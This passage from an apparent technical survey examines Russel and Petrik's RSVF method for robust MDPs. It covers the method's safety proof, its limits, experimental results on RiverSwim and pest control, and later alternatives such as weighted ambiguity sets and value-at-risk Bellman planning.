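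| Smallest safe ball around the posterior mean | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| RSVF ball | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Value at risk, for comparison | – | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Most of the gain over the credible region comes from no longer requiring the ball to contain the true model. The rest comes from moving the centre, which makes the bound exact for both candidates at once.

The ball contains neither the true vector (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which is 0.86 from the centre, nor the posterior mean, which is 0.80 from the centre. The posterior probability that the ball contains the true vector is under 1%, but the bound it gives for each of the two value functions is safe with probability 90%.

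Russel and Petrik's slides continue the sequence with a third value function, (3, 1, 0), at which the loop stops. For this function, the ball's worst case is 0.55 and the value at risk is about 0.7, so the check in step 4 succeeds. The bound is safe but no longer exact, because RSVF fits the ball to the candidates on the list, and the function that passes the check need not be one of them.

In the example, the RSVF ball leaves out the posterior mean, which belongs to the intersection of all the half-spaces P*(v) because at δ = 0.1 it is worth at least g(v) for every v. The ball therefore doesn't contain the whole intersection, although a conference poster by Russel and Petrik describes RSVF as computing "a tight outer approximation" of it. The ball is safe because it reaches K(v) for each candidate, which doesn't require it to contain the intersection.

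### Four versions of the method, 2018 to 2021

The short workshop paper of November 2018 already contains the loop and the linear program, except that Russel and Petrik require the ball to touch the hyperplane p·v = g(v). The program therefore has the equality constraint qᵢ·vᵢ = g(vᵢ), where the later versions have qᵢ·vᵢ ≤ g(vᵢ). They also suggest stopping the loop once the value function falls below the one that the credible region gives.

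The preprint of February 2019 named the sets K and L and replaced the hyperplane with the half-space. Both versions are safe, and they give the same ball for v₁ and v₂ above. The half-space version never needs a larger radius than the hyperplane version and sometimes needs a smaller one, because a ball that already lies inside K(v) doesn't have to reach the boundary of K(v).

But the half-space also allows needlessly low bounds. Take the candidates (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), which rank the three states in the same order. Their values at risk are about 0.29 and 0.86. The single model (0.43, 0.28, 0.29) reproduces both, so a ball of radius zero is enough, and the 2018 program finds it. Under the 2019 definition, the model (1, 0, 0) is an equally good answer, because it lies in both half-spaces and its radius is also zero. It always sends the process to the worst state, so the bound is zero for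 both candidates. The same thing can happen whenever the same next state is worst under every candidate. Any centre that minimizes the radius satisfies the 2019 definition, so an implementation needs another rule to break ties. Russel and Petrik's code must have broken them well in their one-step tests, where RSVF matched the value at risk, but neither 2019 version states a rule.

The preprint calls the use of a growing list "optimistic (and heuristic)". "Optimistic" here means hoping that a few candidates will be enough, not planning for the best case.

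The preprint aimed to find the policy with the greatest lower guarantee on its return. In the NeurIPS version, Russel and Petrik restated this aim, making the percentile criterion the objective and using the robust MDP to bound it from below. They also added the optimal half-space for a known v and the warning against intersecting half-spaces, which together explain why the method needs candidates. The notation in the definition of K can mislead, because it gives the level of the value at risk as 1 − δ/(SA), while the objective uses δ for the same kind of level. The correct quantile is the low one, at δ/(SA), as in the preprint.

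Russel's 2021 dissertation keeps the algorithm and the example with two value functions unchanged. It defines K using the preprint's explicit quantile, which avoids the notational problem, but it also keeps the half-space, so the ties remain.

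## Why the guarantee holds, and its limits

Russel and Petrik's safety theorem applies whenever the loop stops because every ball has passed the check. If RSVF then returns a policy π̂ and a robust value function v̂,

Pr[ p₀·v̂ ≤ ρ(π̂, P*) given the data ] ≥ 1 − δ

The left-hand side concerns an endless series of decisions. The proof reduces it to one inequality per state, each about a single step.

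### From one step to the whole future

Fix the policy π̂. Let T be its ordinary Bellman update under the true model, and T̂ its robust update:

(Tv)(s) = r(s, π̂(s)) + γ p*(s, π̂(s))·v

(T̂v)(s) = r(s, π̂(s)) + γ · min over p in P(s, π̂(s)) of p·v

The robust value function satisfies v̂ = T̂v̂, and the policy's true value function v satisfies v = Tv. The lemma behind the theorem is that if T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂ in every state, then v̂ ≤ v in every state. The proof takes one line:

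v̂ − v = T̂v̂ − Tv ≤ Tv̂ − Tv = γP(v̂ − v)

Here P is the matrix of true transition probabilities under π̂, and the rewards cancel in the last step. Rearranging gives (I − γP)(v̂ − v) ≤ 0. The inverse of I − γP is I + γP + γ²P² + …, which has no negative entries, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality and gives v̂ − v ≤ 0.

The argument also works without matrices. At the state where v̂ exceeds v by the most, the excess is at most γ times the average excess in the next states. It is therefore at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number because γ < 1.

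In the looping version of the running example, where s₃ is worth 10, the robust value of s₁ is about 4.0. One true update of that value gives 0.9 × (0.3 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 10), or about 5.6. This is above 4.0, so the lemma applies, and the true value is higher, about 6.2.

Both sides of the lemma's condition use v̂. The true value function, which nobody knows, appears only in the conclusion.

### One inequality for each state

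With the reward and γ removed, the condition for a state s and its chosen action is

min over p in P(s, a) of p·v̂ ≤ p*(s, a)·v̂

Once the data are fixed, the worst case on the left-hand side is a fixed number, and only p* is uncertain. By the definition of g, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA) exactly when this worst case is at most g(v̂). This happens exactly when the ambiguity set intersects K(v̂), so the loop's check is sufficient and necessary.

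Each of the SA inequalities fails with probability at most δ/(SA), so by the union bound they all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the lemma gives v̂ ≤ v in every state, and averaging over the initial distribution gives the theorem.

The proof assumes that the bounds hold for every state-action pair, but the lemma requires only one inequality per state, for the action that π̂ takes. The actions that π̂ rejects affect which policy is chosen, but that policy's safety does not depend on their bounds. A level of δ/S for each pair would therefore be enough, and Lobo and colleagues use that level in their later method. With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, the level rises from 0.00005 to 0.0005. If p·v̂ is roughly normal, the safety margin shrinks by about 15%, from 3.9 to 3.3 standard deviations.

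### Which value functions the bound must cover

Russel and Petrik explain the advantage over confidence regions by comparing three conditions on an ambiguity set. They differ in where "for every v" stands relative to the probability. For a single state and action:

- **All at once:** Pr[ min p·v ≤ p*·v for every v ] ≥ 1 − δ
- **Each separately:** for every v, Pr[ min p·v ≤ p*·v ] ≥ 1 − δ
- **Computed function only:** Pr[ min p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂ ] ≥ 1 − δ

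A confidence region meets the condition for all v at once. A closed convex set that meets this condition must also be a confidence region, because if p* lies outside the set, some v has a lower expected value under p* than under any distribution in the set. Gupta's sets meet the condition for each v separately, and RSVF's sets meet it only for the computed value function.

The three-model example from the previous section shows that they differ. Models A = (0, 0.4, 0.6) and B = (0.4, 0, 0.6) each have probability 8%, and C = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has probability 84%. Let M be the midpoint of A and B, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and take δ = 0.1.

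The line segment from C to M contains only one of the three possible models, so its bounds hold for every v at once with a probability of just 84%. For any single v, however, they are safe at the 90% level. M's value is the average of A's and B's, so it can't exceed both, and the bound can therefore be too high under A or under B but never under both. If the computed values are (1, 1, 0), the planner can also drop C, because M alone gives 0.4, which is exactly the value at risk. For the values (0, 0, 1), M alone gives 0.6, which is too high because the true value is 0.2 with probability 84%.

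So a set that RSVF fits to one value function may be badly wrong for another. The ball that the previous section fitted to (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) is centred at (0, 0.63, 0.37). For a policy whose next-state values are (0, 1, 0), the expected value is the probability of reaching the second state, and the ball gives it a lower bound of 0.55. The posterior mean of that probability is 0.23, and the chance that it reaches 0.55 is under 1%. Someone who wants to compare the new policy with the one in use could evaluate both with a credible region, but not with RSVF's sets. Russel and Petrik regard a guarantee for all policies as unnecessary, since the planner returns only one.

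### Why the data have to stay fixed

In the Bayesian setting, computing v̂ from the data does not cause the optimizer's curse. The posterior already takes the data into account, and v̂ is computed from the posterior, so v̂ is a constant given the data. The true optimal value function remains random because it depends on the unknown P*. Russel and Petrik call this distinction "subtle, but crucial", and they state that RSVF does not work when frequentist guarantees are required.

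In the frequentist setting the data are random, so v̂ is random too, and it can depend on the same sampling errors that distort the estimated probabilities. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 next states with probability 0.01, and the log contains 1,000 transitions. In an extreme case, the value function computed from this log gives 1 to every next state that appears more than ten times and 0 to the rest. About 42 states qualify. Their true probabilities add up to about 0.42, but their observed frequencies add up to about 0.54, because the states were selected for being over-represented. If the 42 states had been picked in advance, their observed total would exceed the true total by more than 0.02 in only about 10% of datasets.

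With a uniform prior, g(v̂) would be about 0.51 at the 90% level, so for this true vector the lower bound is too high in almost every dataset. The Bayesian guarantee still holds because it averages over true vectors drawn from the prior, and 100 nearly equal probabilities are extremely unlikely under a uniform prior. The Hoeffding set's guarantee holds even for this vector, because its union bound also covers subsets of next states chosen after seeing the data.

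Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, face the same dependence on the data when they shape a frequentist set to suit a value function. Their inequalities require weights independent of the data, so they advise optimizing the weights on a separate dataset. This is enough for them because their set still contains the true model with high probability. It would not solve the problem for RSVF, because the planner gets v̂ by solving the MDP with the finished sets, so v̂ depends on whatever data determined those sets.

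### A safe estimate can be far too low

As Russel and Petrik acknowledge, the theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value. They expect RSVF to do much better than trivial safe estimates because it closely approximates the best set for a known value function, but they leave analysis of the approximation error out of scope and rely on experiments. In the preprint, they add that the choice of prior can make RSVF's advantage over confidence regions arbitrarily large or small.

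Bounds on this gap exist for two related methods. Behzadian and colleagues define the span of a set as the largest difference in value between two of its members. They prove that the robust return falls short of the best possible value of the percentile criterion by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span. But their theorem assumes that the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, which an RSVF ball need not do. Lobo and colleagues prove a similar bound for planning directly with value at risk, using the distance between a high and a low quantile of the one-step value. This bound doesn't apply to RSVF either, because under the touching condition a ball's worst case can be lower than g(v̂) by any amount.

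Even with exact one-step bounds, the proof is considerably more conservative than the percentile criterion requires. In 2018 Russel and Petrik attributed excess caution to the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity. The union bound adds little caution if the posteriors of different states are independent. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, the exact allowance per state would be 0.000513 instead of 0.0005. Requiring all the inequalities to hold at once adds more, because the lemma then bounds the value of every state, although the percentile criterion concerns only the average over initial states, and errors in different states tend to cancel.

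Suppose a process passes through 100 uncertain states, and each contributes an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to the return. Ignoring discounting, the total error has standard deviation 10σ, so the 5% value at risk is about 16σ below the mean. The proof requires a margin of 3.3σ in each state, which adds up to about 330σ.

Once the policy is known, a planner can recover much of this by drawing complete models from the posterior, computing the return of π̂ in each, and taking the δ-quantile of the results. Apart from sampling error, this is the value at risk of the policy's return, so it is safe and at least as high as p₀·v̂. The robust MDP is then needed only to find the policy. Lobo and colleagues score policies this way in their experiments, using posterior models held out for testing. The calculation also works for a policy already in use, which RSVF's own bound doesn't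 cover.

### The loop may not stop

Each new candidate changes the balls, which changes v̂, and the new v̂ may fail the check again. The construction does not rule out an endless sequence of value functions, each failing by less than the one before. Russel argues in the dissertation that the algorithm takes polynomial time because each round does, but that follows only if the number of rounds is also limited.

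The value functions can increase from one round to the next, as the looping example shows, although Russel and Petrik stated in 2018 that they never do. The first candidate is (5.7, 0, 10), which has a value at risk of about 5.0. Any model that gives this candidate an expected value of 5.0 is a valid ball of radius zero, and one such model is (0.88, 0.12, 0). This model never reaches s₃, so solving the MDP gives s₁ a value of 0. The ball passes the check easily, but suppose a ball elsewhere in the MDP fails. The planner then adds the new value function, (0, 0, 10), to the list, so the ball at s₁ must also match that function's value at risk, about 2.9. The model (0.37, 0.34, 0.29) matches both values at risk, and the value of s₁ rises from 0 to about 3.9.

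The 2019 implementation's switch to credible regions after 100 rounds keeps the estimate safe but loses the intended advantage of RSVF. In their preprint, Russel and Petrik suggest using credible regions only for the state-action pairs that fail the check. Doing this once may not be enough, because replacing some sets changes v̂ and may cause a pair that passed before to fail. Repeating the check and replacing the set for every failing pair would leave no failures within SA further rounds, since a pair can't fail again once its set has been replaced.

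Planning directly with value at risk doesn't have this problem. Lobo and colleagues prove that their update, like the ordinary one, shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times what it was. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, repeating the update 66 times gets within 0.01 of its solution.

### Quantiles from a limited number of draws

The theorem assumes that g(v) is known exactly, but the planner estimates it from posterior draws. Russel and Petrik omit the analysis of the resulting error, calling it "simple but tedious".

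Lobo and colleagues supply part of it. For a small error ε, their analysis puts the number of draws that keeps the estimated quantile within ε of the true one, with probability 1 − ζ, at about

log(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²)

where η is the probability density of p·v at the quantile. In the running example η is about 1.4, so an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 9,000 draws. Russel and Petrik used 1,000.

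More states and actions push each state-action pair's quantile further into the tail, where draws are rare. With 100 pairs and δ = 0.1, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 draws lie above the true quantile, in which case even the smallest draw gives a bound that is too high. It takes about 3,000 draws to be 95% sure that at least one falls below the quantile. One of Russel and Petrik's test problems has 20 states, two actions and a 90% target, so each of its quantiles depends on the two or three lowest draws.

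The loop uses the same draws to build the balls and to check v̂, so v̂ depends on the draws, and an error in g(v̂) can be larger than it would be for a function chosen in advance. Using fresh draws for the final check would remove this dependence.

### The guarantee depends on the prior

If the prior is wrong, the posterior probabilities and the 1 − δ in the theorem are wrong too. Suppose the planner in the running example replaces the uniform prior with Dirichlet(1, 1, 20), which is equivalent to adding 19 imaginary transitions to the third state. The ten real transitions turn this into Dirichlet(4, 3, 25). The lower bound for the third probability at the 90% level is then about 0.69, although the true value is 0.5. More data would correct the mistake, and after 1,000 transitions in the same proportions the bound would be about 0.49. But batch methods like RSVF are meant for problems where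 data are scarce.

One reviewer of Russel and Petrik's NeurIPS paper made this the main objection. Safety guarantees, the reviewer wrote, are most useful when they hold regardless of what the user knows about the problem, as those from concentration inequalities do. And if the prior is accurate, the planner could simply find the policy that does best on average over the posterior, so what does robustness add? (The reviewer recommended acceptance after reading the authors' response.)

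The point about generality is correct, and Russel and Petrik concede part of it. They list the need for a prior among the drawbacks of Bayesian methods, but maintain that Bayesian and frequentist approaches have different advantages. The question about averages has a clearer answer, because the policy with the best average can still carry a serious risk. Suppose one policy earns 10 under models with a total probability of 90% and loses 50 under the rest, while another earns 3 under every model. The first has the better average, 4 against 3, but its value at risk at the 5% level is −50. A hospital or a farm may reasonably prefer the second, since it will use only one policy and only one of the models is true.

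## What the 2018 and 2019 experiments found

The safety theorem doesn't limit how far RSVF's estimate can fall below the truth, so Russel and Petrik measured the gap in simulations. They chose a true model, simulated datasets from it, and ran several planning methods on each dataset. They measured error as the absolute difference between a method's estimate and the return of the best policy under the true model. They call this error regret, but it is not the regret used in exploration. Most tests aimed for 95% safety, with roughly 20 to 100 transitions from each state.

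The experiments compared RSVF with credible regions, the Hoeffding set and its smaller monotone version, and planning with the mean model as if it were correct. For the Hoeffding sets, Russel and Petrik assumed that any transition missing from the log was impossible. This tightens the bound in problems where most transitions really are impossible, but it weakens the guarantee because possible transitions can be missing too. For example, a next state with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 transitions.

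The error of a safe estimate is the return lost by not choosing the best policy plus the amount by which the estimate understates the chosen policy's return. The results include only this total. The measure penalizes high and low estimates equally, so any method that gives deliberately low estimates is at a disadvantage against the mean model, which has no such protection. A reviewer of Russel and Petrik's NeurIPS paper objected that RSVF did worse than the mean model on every task, but it is more useful to compare the robust methods with each other and to consider their violation rates. The violation rate is the share of datasets in which the supposed lower bound exceeds the true return.

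### One step with known values

In the simplest test, a single action leads from one state to one of five others, with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The true model is drawn from the prior, a uniform Dirichlet distribution, and the results are averages over 200 datasets of each size. RSVF receives the value function in advance and needs only one round, so this test shows the most it could gain.

RSVF had a smaller error than credible regions, and credible regions had a smaller error than both Hoeffding sets. For example, suppose 100 transitions include 20 to each next state, so the action's value under the mean model is 3. At the 95% level, the lower bound is 2.77 with RSVF, about 2.5 with the credible region, 2.39 with the monotone set and 2.28 with the Hoeffding set.

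RSVF's bound was too high in about 5% of the datasets, which is what a 95% guarantee allows, while the bounds from credible regions and Hoeffding sets were never too high. In the worked case, the credible region's bound is 3.7 posterior standard deviations below the mean, so it would be too high only about 1 time in 10,000. The mean model gives no meaningful protection, because its estimate is near the middle of the plausible values and so is too high about half the time.

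A second version of the test simulates stock control. The shop has five units and orders nothing, so its next stock level is five minus the demand. Demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The prior on the mean is normal and centred on 3. The mean now determines all five probabilities, and the Bayesian methods can use this. Credible regions did much better than the Hoeffding sets, and RSVF did better still. The violation rates were almost the same as before.

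### RiverSwim and the pest population

RiverSwim is a standard benchmark, which Russel and Petrik took from a 2008 paper by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman and used again for OFVF. Six states in a row represent positions in a river, and the swimmer can go left with the current or right against it. In the version that Russel's dissertation describes, swimming left always succeeds, and doing so at the left end earns 5 per step. Swimming right from a middle state moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.3, leaves them in place with probability 0.6 and sweeps them back with probability 0.1. From the left end, the swimmer advances with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. At the right end, swimming right holds the position with probability 0.3, which earns 10,000, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer back. The planner must choose between a small, certain reward and a large one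 that takes many attempts to reach. (The RSVF test must have used much smaller rewards, because its plotted errors are at most about 35.)

Over 100 datasets, credible regions improved only slightly on the Hoeffding sets, while RSVF did significantly better than both. Russel and Petrik attribute the credible regions' small improvement to the uninformative prior, which was uniform over all six states. This prior also fits RiverSwim badly, since no action there can lead to more than three states. After 20 leftward swims that all ended in the same state, the posterior still assigns a 19% probability to the other five states, which the modified Hoeffding sets exclude.

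The other full problem concerns an invasive species. In each period, the population multiplies by a growth rate, up to the largest size the environment can support. A land manager decides whether to apply a treatment that lowers the growth rate. The growth rate varies at random, and the manager sees only a noisy count of the population. The states are 20 levels of this count. Rewards reflect the costs of treatment and of a large population. Russel and Petrik chose this problem because its growth model provides a meaningful prior, which standard benchmarks such as balancing a pole on a cart lack.

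In the 2018 paper, RSVF's bounds on this problem were tighter than those of credible regions "by almost a factor of 2". RSVF also ranked first among the robust methods in the 2019 papers, but the figure's caption gives a safety level of 90%, while the text gives 95% for all experiments. The 2018 figure and Russel's dissertation defence slides also give 95%. The difference matters little because, with 40 state-action pairs, the margin for a normal quantity would be 2.8 standard deviations at the 90% level and 3.0 at the 95% level.

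The plots don't distinguish runs in which RSVF's loop stopped by itself from runs that switched to credible regions after 100 rounds. If some runs switched, the RSVF curves partly reflect the method that RSVF is meant to improve on.

### Why the bounds never failed

Every robust method, including RSVF, had a violation rate of 0% on both full problems. If RSVF's true rate on RiverSwim had been 5%, the chance of seeing no violations in 100 datasets would have been only 0.6%. RSVF's bounds were therefore lower than they needed to be, at least for the model tested.

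In 2018, Russel and Petrik named three causes of extra caution: the union bound, the approximate sets and rectangularity. None of these affects the single-state test, which has one state-action pair, one value function and one step. In a full problem, the extra caution at each step compounds.

A simplified river shows how. A swimmer has to cross five stretches to reach a prize worth 100, and γ is 0.9. Each attempt at a stretch either succeeds, with an unknown probability p, or leaves the swimmer in place. Solving the Bellman equation for one stretch shows that the value at its start is the value at its end multiplied by

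γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose the prior is uniform and the log contains 100 attempts at each stretch, 30 of them successful. The posterior mean of p is then 0.30, and the multiplier is 0.73. The table shows the value at the start of the river under increasingly cautious calculations.

| Success probability used | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean on every stretch | 21 |
| Whole river at once: 5% value at risk of the return | 18 |
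| 5% quantile on every stretch | 14 |
| 0.42% quantile on every stretch | 10 |

The percentile criterion requires only the drop from 21 to 18. The drop to 14 comes from rectangularity, which lets the adversary make all five stretches hard at once. The drop to 10 comes from the union bound, which divides the 5% allowance among 12 state-action pairs, the number in RiverSwim. The final multiplier is only 13% lower than the one at the posterior mean, but over five stretches this halves the value. Fewer than one in a million models drawn from the posterior would give a value below 10, so an experiment with 100 datasets would almost certainly show no violations.

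Every one-step bound in this calculation is exact, whereas RSVF's bounds often aren't because a single L1 ball must work for several value functions. The gaps also compound from step to step. The preprint suggests that sets of other shapes and weaker forms of rectangularity would help, and later researchers have worked on both.

The compounding can be severe. In another RiverSwim experiment in Russel's dissertation, with the 10,000 reward and 100 transitions for each state and action, ordinary credible regions guaranteed a return of only 1,152 at the 95% level, while the best policy earned 56,687.

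### How good were the policies?

A tight bound doesn't guarantee a good policy, and the 2018 and 2019 tests didn't report the policies' true return separately. The dissertation later reported it for three problems. One was a modified RiverSwim in which swimming right moves the swimmer left, right or nowhere with equal probability. The others were deciding when to repair an ageing machine and deciding how much stock to order. The table gives each policy's average return on test data.

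| Problem | Mean model | Credible region | RSVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 221.90 | 107.77 | 220.81 |
| Machine repair | −12.46 | −15.68 | −14.14 |
| Inventory | 226.47 | 208.73 | 216.54 |

RSVF's policy had a higher average return than the credible region's policy on all three problems. On RiverSwim, its return was less than 1% below the mean model's, while the credible region's policy earned about half the mean model's return.

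The ranking changed when Russel scored the same policies by entropic risk, defined as −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)] for a random return X. With α = 0.9, a return 10 lower gets about 8,100 times the weight, so the score depends mainly on the worst outcomes. RSVF scored below the credible region on all three problems (1.59 against 46.15 on RiverSwim), and even below the mean model on two of them.

RSVF's guarantee covers only the expected return. These risk scores don't test that guarantee because they reflect bad luck within a run as well as errors in the model. For people who need to avoid even a single bad run, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, developed planning methods that guard against both bad luck and model errors.

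The 2018 and 2019 tests used problems with at most 20 states, so they don't show whether RSVF's advantage grows with the number of states or whether the loop takes too many rounds on larger problems. Russel and Petrik didn't measure running time, arguing that the method is for problems limited by data rather than computation. Each dataset for the full problems had the same number of transitions from every state, whereas a real log mostly covers the states that the existing policy visits.

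None of the tests used a prior that was both confident and wrong. The uniform prior was a poor fit for RiverSwim, but it was weak enough for 100 transitions to outweigh it. The reviewer who objected to the comparison with the mean model asked for a test with a bad prior, or with far more states relative to the data, but the published paper kept the preprint's test problems.

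## Planning after RSVF, 2019 to 2023: reshaping the set, then doing without it

RSVF fits its balls to the value function by moving and shrinking them, but the loop that does this may not stop. Petrik's group later found two simpler ways to use the value function. One keeps the credible region and changes only its shape, and the other drops the ambiguity set and plans with value at risk directly.

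### Weighting the next states

In an ordinary credible region, a change in any next state's probability counts the same. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, instead gave each next state i a positive weight wᵢ. Their set contains every probability vector p for which

Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ

where p̄ is the posterior mean. A high weight makes it expensive for the adversary to change that state's probability, so the ball is narrow in that direction. A low weight makes the ball wide. Behzadian and colleagues developed the same idea in a longer paper, which they first posted in October 2019.

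The weights come from a limit on how much damage the adversary can do. Let z be the values of the next states and λ any fixed number. Both p and p̄ add up to one, so subtracting λ from every value doesn't change the difference between p·z and p̄·z. A model in the ball can therefore lower the expected value by at most

ψ · max over i of |zᵢ − λ| / wᵢ

Multiplying all the weights by the same number only rescales the ball, so the method fixes the sum of the squared weights at one. The limit is then smallest when the ratio is the same for every state, which makes each weight proportional to |zᵢ − λ|. The method sets λ to the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, so the ball is narrow for the best and worst next states and wide for those with values near the midpoint.

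In the one-step test from the previous section, the next states are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the log contains 20 transitions to each. The midpoint is 3, so the weights are proportional to 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, with a tiny positive number in place of the zero. Under equal weights, moving probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value twice as much per unit of distance as moving it from the best state to the middle one. Under the new weights, the two moves lower it equally per unit of distance. This raises the lower bound at the 95% level from about 2.5 to about 2.67, closer to the value at risk of 2.77.

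When the next states have only two distinct values, each is equally far from the midpoint, so all the weights are equal and the weighting changes nothing. In the running example, with values (0, 0, 1), the bound stays at 0.21. A second version of the method, which limits the largest single weighted difference (the L∞ distance) instead of the sum, helps here. It uses the median of z for λ and makes the weights proportional to the cube root of |zᵢ − λ|. In the example the median is 0, so only the third state has any weight, and the set becomes an interval for the third probability. The bound rises to about 0.24. Russel and colleagues therefore recommend the L∞ version when only a few states have unusual values.

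No weighting can raise the bound above the value at risk, 0.29. If a set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, its worst case is at or below the true value with at least that probability, so by definition it can't exceed the value at risk. RSVF reaches 0.29 because its ball doesn't have to contain the true model.

In return, weighting is simpler, with no loop and no final check. Behzadian and colleagues solve the posterior-mean model once to get approximate values, compute the weights from them, and then choose the radius so that the ball contains the true model with the required probability. If the approximate values are poor, the ball has an unsuitable shape and the bound is low but still safe.

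### What the weights gained in tests

Russel and colleagues tested the weights on four problems, using 100 transitions from each state-action pair and 10,000 posterior draws. The table shows the return that the L1 credible region guaranteed at the 95% level. In cart-pole, the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart.

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 2,278 | 21,591 |
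| Pest population | −107,348 | −7,552 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 |
| Cart-pole | 23.9 | 26.4 |

The guarantee for RiverSwim rose more than ninefold, and the guaranteed cost of the pest population fell by 93%. The published algorithm applies the 95% confidence level to each state-action pair separately, but the accompanying text divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the pairs. If the code followed the algorithm, the guarantees hold with less than 95% confidence overall, though this affects both columns equally.

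The 2021 version measured each guarantee's shortfall from the best return in the posterior-mean model, divided by the size of that return. Behzadian and colleagues report that weighting reduced this shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on average over five problems, but the returns in their appendix imply a factor of about 2.3. Most of the difference comes from cart-pole, where their summary gives a shortfall of 0.12 and the appendix returns give 0.26. The benefit varied widely between problems. The shortfall fell from about 1.5 to 0.41 in machine repair, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 in inventory management.

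These tests used only 20 posterior draws, which is too few for the stated confidence. Even a ball that contains all 20 draws misses a new draw about 5% of the time, but to meet the stated confidence across RiverSwim's 12 state-action pairs, each ball can miss only 0.4% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence of how the shapes compare than of whether the guarantees hold.

Neither paper tested RSVF. Behzadian and colleagues claim significantly better guarantees than earlier work, including Russel and Petrik's, but the baseline they took from that work was the unweighted credible region. The one-step calculations above favour RSVF, but the ranking could reverse in a full problem, because RSVF's single ball must suit several value functions and can be loose for the final one.

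### Planning with the quantile itself

When the planner knows the value function, the ambiguity set serves only to reproduce a number that the planner can already compute from posterior draws. Lobo and colleagues (2023) put that number straight into the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_α [ p(s, a)·(r(s, a) + γv) ]

Here p(s, a) is random and follows the posterior. The reward may depend on the next state, so r(s, a) is a vector, like v. The right-hand side is the VaR Bellman operator, which turns any guess at the value function into a new one. The planner looks for the operator's fixed point, the function that the operator leaves unchanged.

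Two properties ensure that repeated updates converge to the fixed point. First, the operator is monotone, so raising the input values never lowers an output value. If u is at least v in every state, the expected value under u is at least as high for every posterior draw, and so is the quantile over those draws. Second, adding a constant c to every input value adds γc to every output value, because each p sums to one.

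Take any two value functions u and v, and let c be the largest gap between them. Then u lies between v − c and v + c in every state. By the two properties, the updated u lies between the updated v minus γc and the updated v plus γc. Each update reduces the largest gap to at most γ times its previous size. The operator is therefore a contraction, so value iteration converges to the operator's only fixed point, as in an ordinary MDP.

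In the looping version of the running example, where s₃ is worth 10, the method starts from a guess that s₁ is worth 0. The 10% quantile of the expected next value is then 2.9, and discounting gives 2.6. Using 2.6 as the value of s₁ and repeating gives 3.5, then 3.8, then 3.9, and the sequence settles at about 4.0. Each step recomputes the quantile from the new values, so there is no set to update.

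In practice, the planner estimates each quantile from posterior draws, as RSVF does. It reuses the same M draws in every round, so the computed update is also a contraction. One round takes time proportional to S²AM.

The safety guarantee follows from the same lemma as RSVF's. At the fixed point, each state's value equals a quantile of its one-step value, so the one-step inequality for that state fails with probability at most α. With α = δ/S, the value function is a lower bound in every state at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Removing the maximization over actions gives the same guarantee for any fixed policy, so the method can evaluate the current policy as well as a new one, which RSVF's sets can't do safely.

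### A worked example

Lobo and colleagues compare their method with the credible region on a problem with a single uncertain step. The process ends in one of three states, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), and δ is 0.2.

The first two rewards are equal, so the expected return depends only on the third probability:

return = 0.25 − 1.25 p₃

The posterior of p₃ is Beta(1, 20), so the probability that p₃ is at most x is 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. This equals 0.8 when x = 1 − 0.2^(1/20), or about 0.077. The value at risk of the return is therefore 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, or about 0.15. The paper gives 0.17. An estimate from 100 posterior draws would have a standard error of about 0.01, so sampling error could explain the difference.

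The paper reports a radius of 0.277 for the credible region, based on 100 draws. The adversary can move about 0.14 of probability to the third state, which lowers the guaranteed return to 0.025. Most of that radius covers errors in how probability is split between the first two states, but those errors can't affect the return because the two states have equal rewards.

Behzadian and colleagues used the same posterior and rewards to illustrate weighting, with weights proportional to 0.25, 0.25 and 1. These weights correspond to λ = 0; the midpoint rule would have made them equal. They report a guarantee of 0.16, which is slightly above the exact value at risk and so can't be correct for a set that contains the true model with probability 80%. With many draws, these weights give about 0.08 and equal weights give about zero, so weighting recovers roughly half of what the credible region loses.

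### Why RSVF can't give a higher bound

The definitions imply a simple relation between the two methods. Suppose RSVF stops because every ball has passed its check, and let v̂ be its robust value function. The check ensures that for each state and action the worst case over the ball is at most the value at risk of p·v̂. Replacing each worst case by the value at risk can therefore only raise the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. Writing T for the VaR Bellman operator at the same level, δ/(SA), we get

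v̂ ≤ Tv̂

in every state. Because T is monotone, applying it to both sides gives Tv̂ ≤ T²v̂, and continuing in this way gives

v̂ ≤ Tv̂ ≤ T²v̂ ≤ …

This sequence converges to the fixed point of T, so RSVF's value function is at or below the fixed point in every state. In the looping example, RSVF's second round gave s₁ a value of about 3.9, just below the fixed point of 4.0.

The same argument applies to credible regions, weighted or not, and to any other rectangular set whose one-step bounds are safe for its own robust value function. None of these sets can give a higher guarantee than the VaR fixed point at the same level. The planner can also use the level δ/S instead of δ/(SA), which can raise the fixed point but never lower it.

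The result applies only to the guarantees. Two methods can produce the same policy with different bounds, and a policy with a lower bound can yield a higher return. The result also assumes that both methods use the same quantiles, whether exact or estimated from the same draws.

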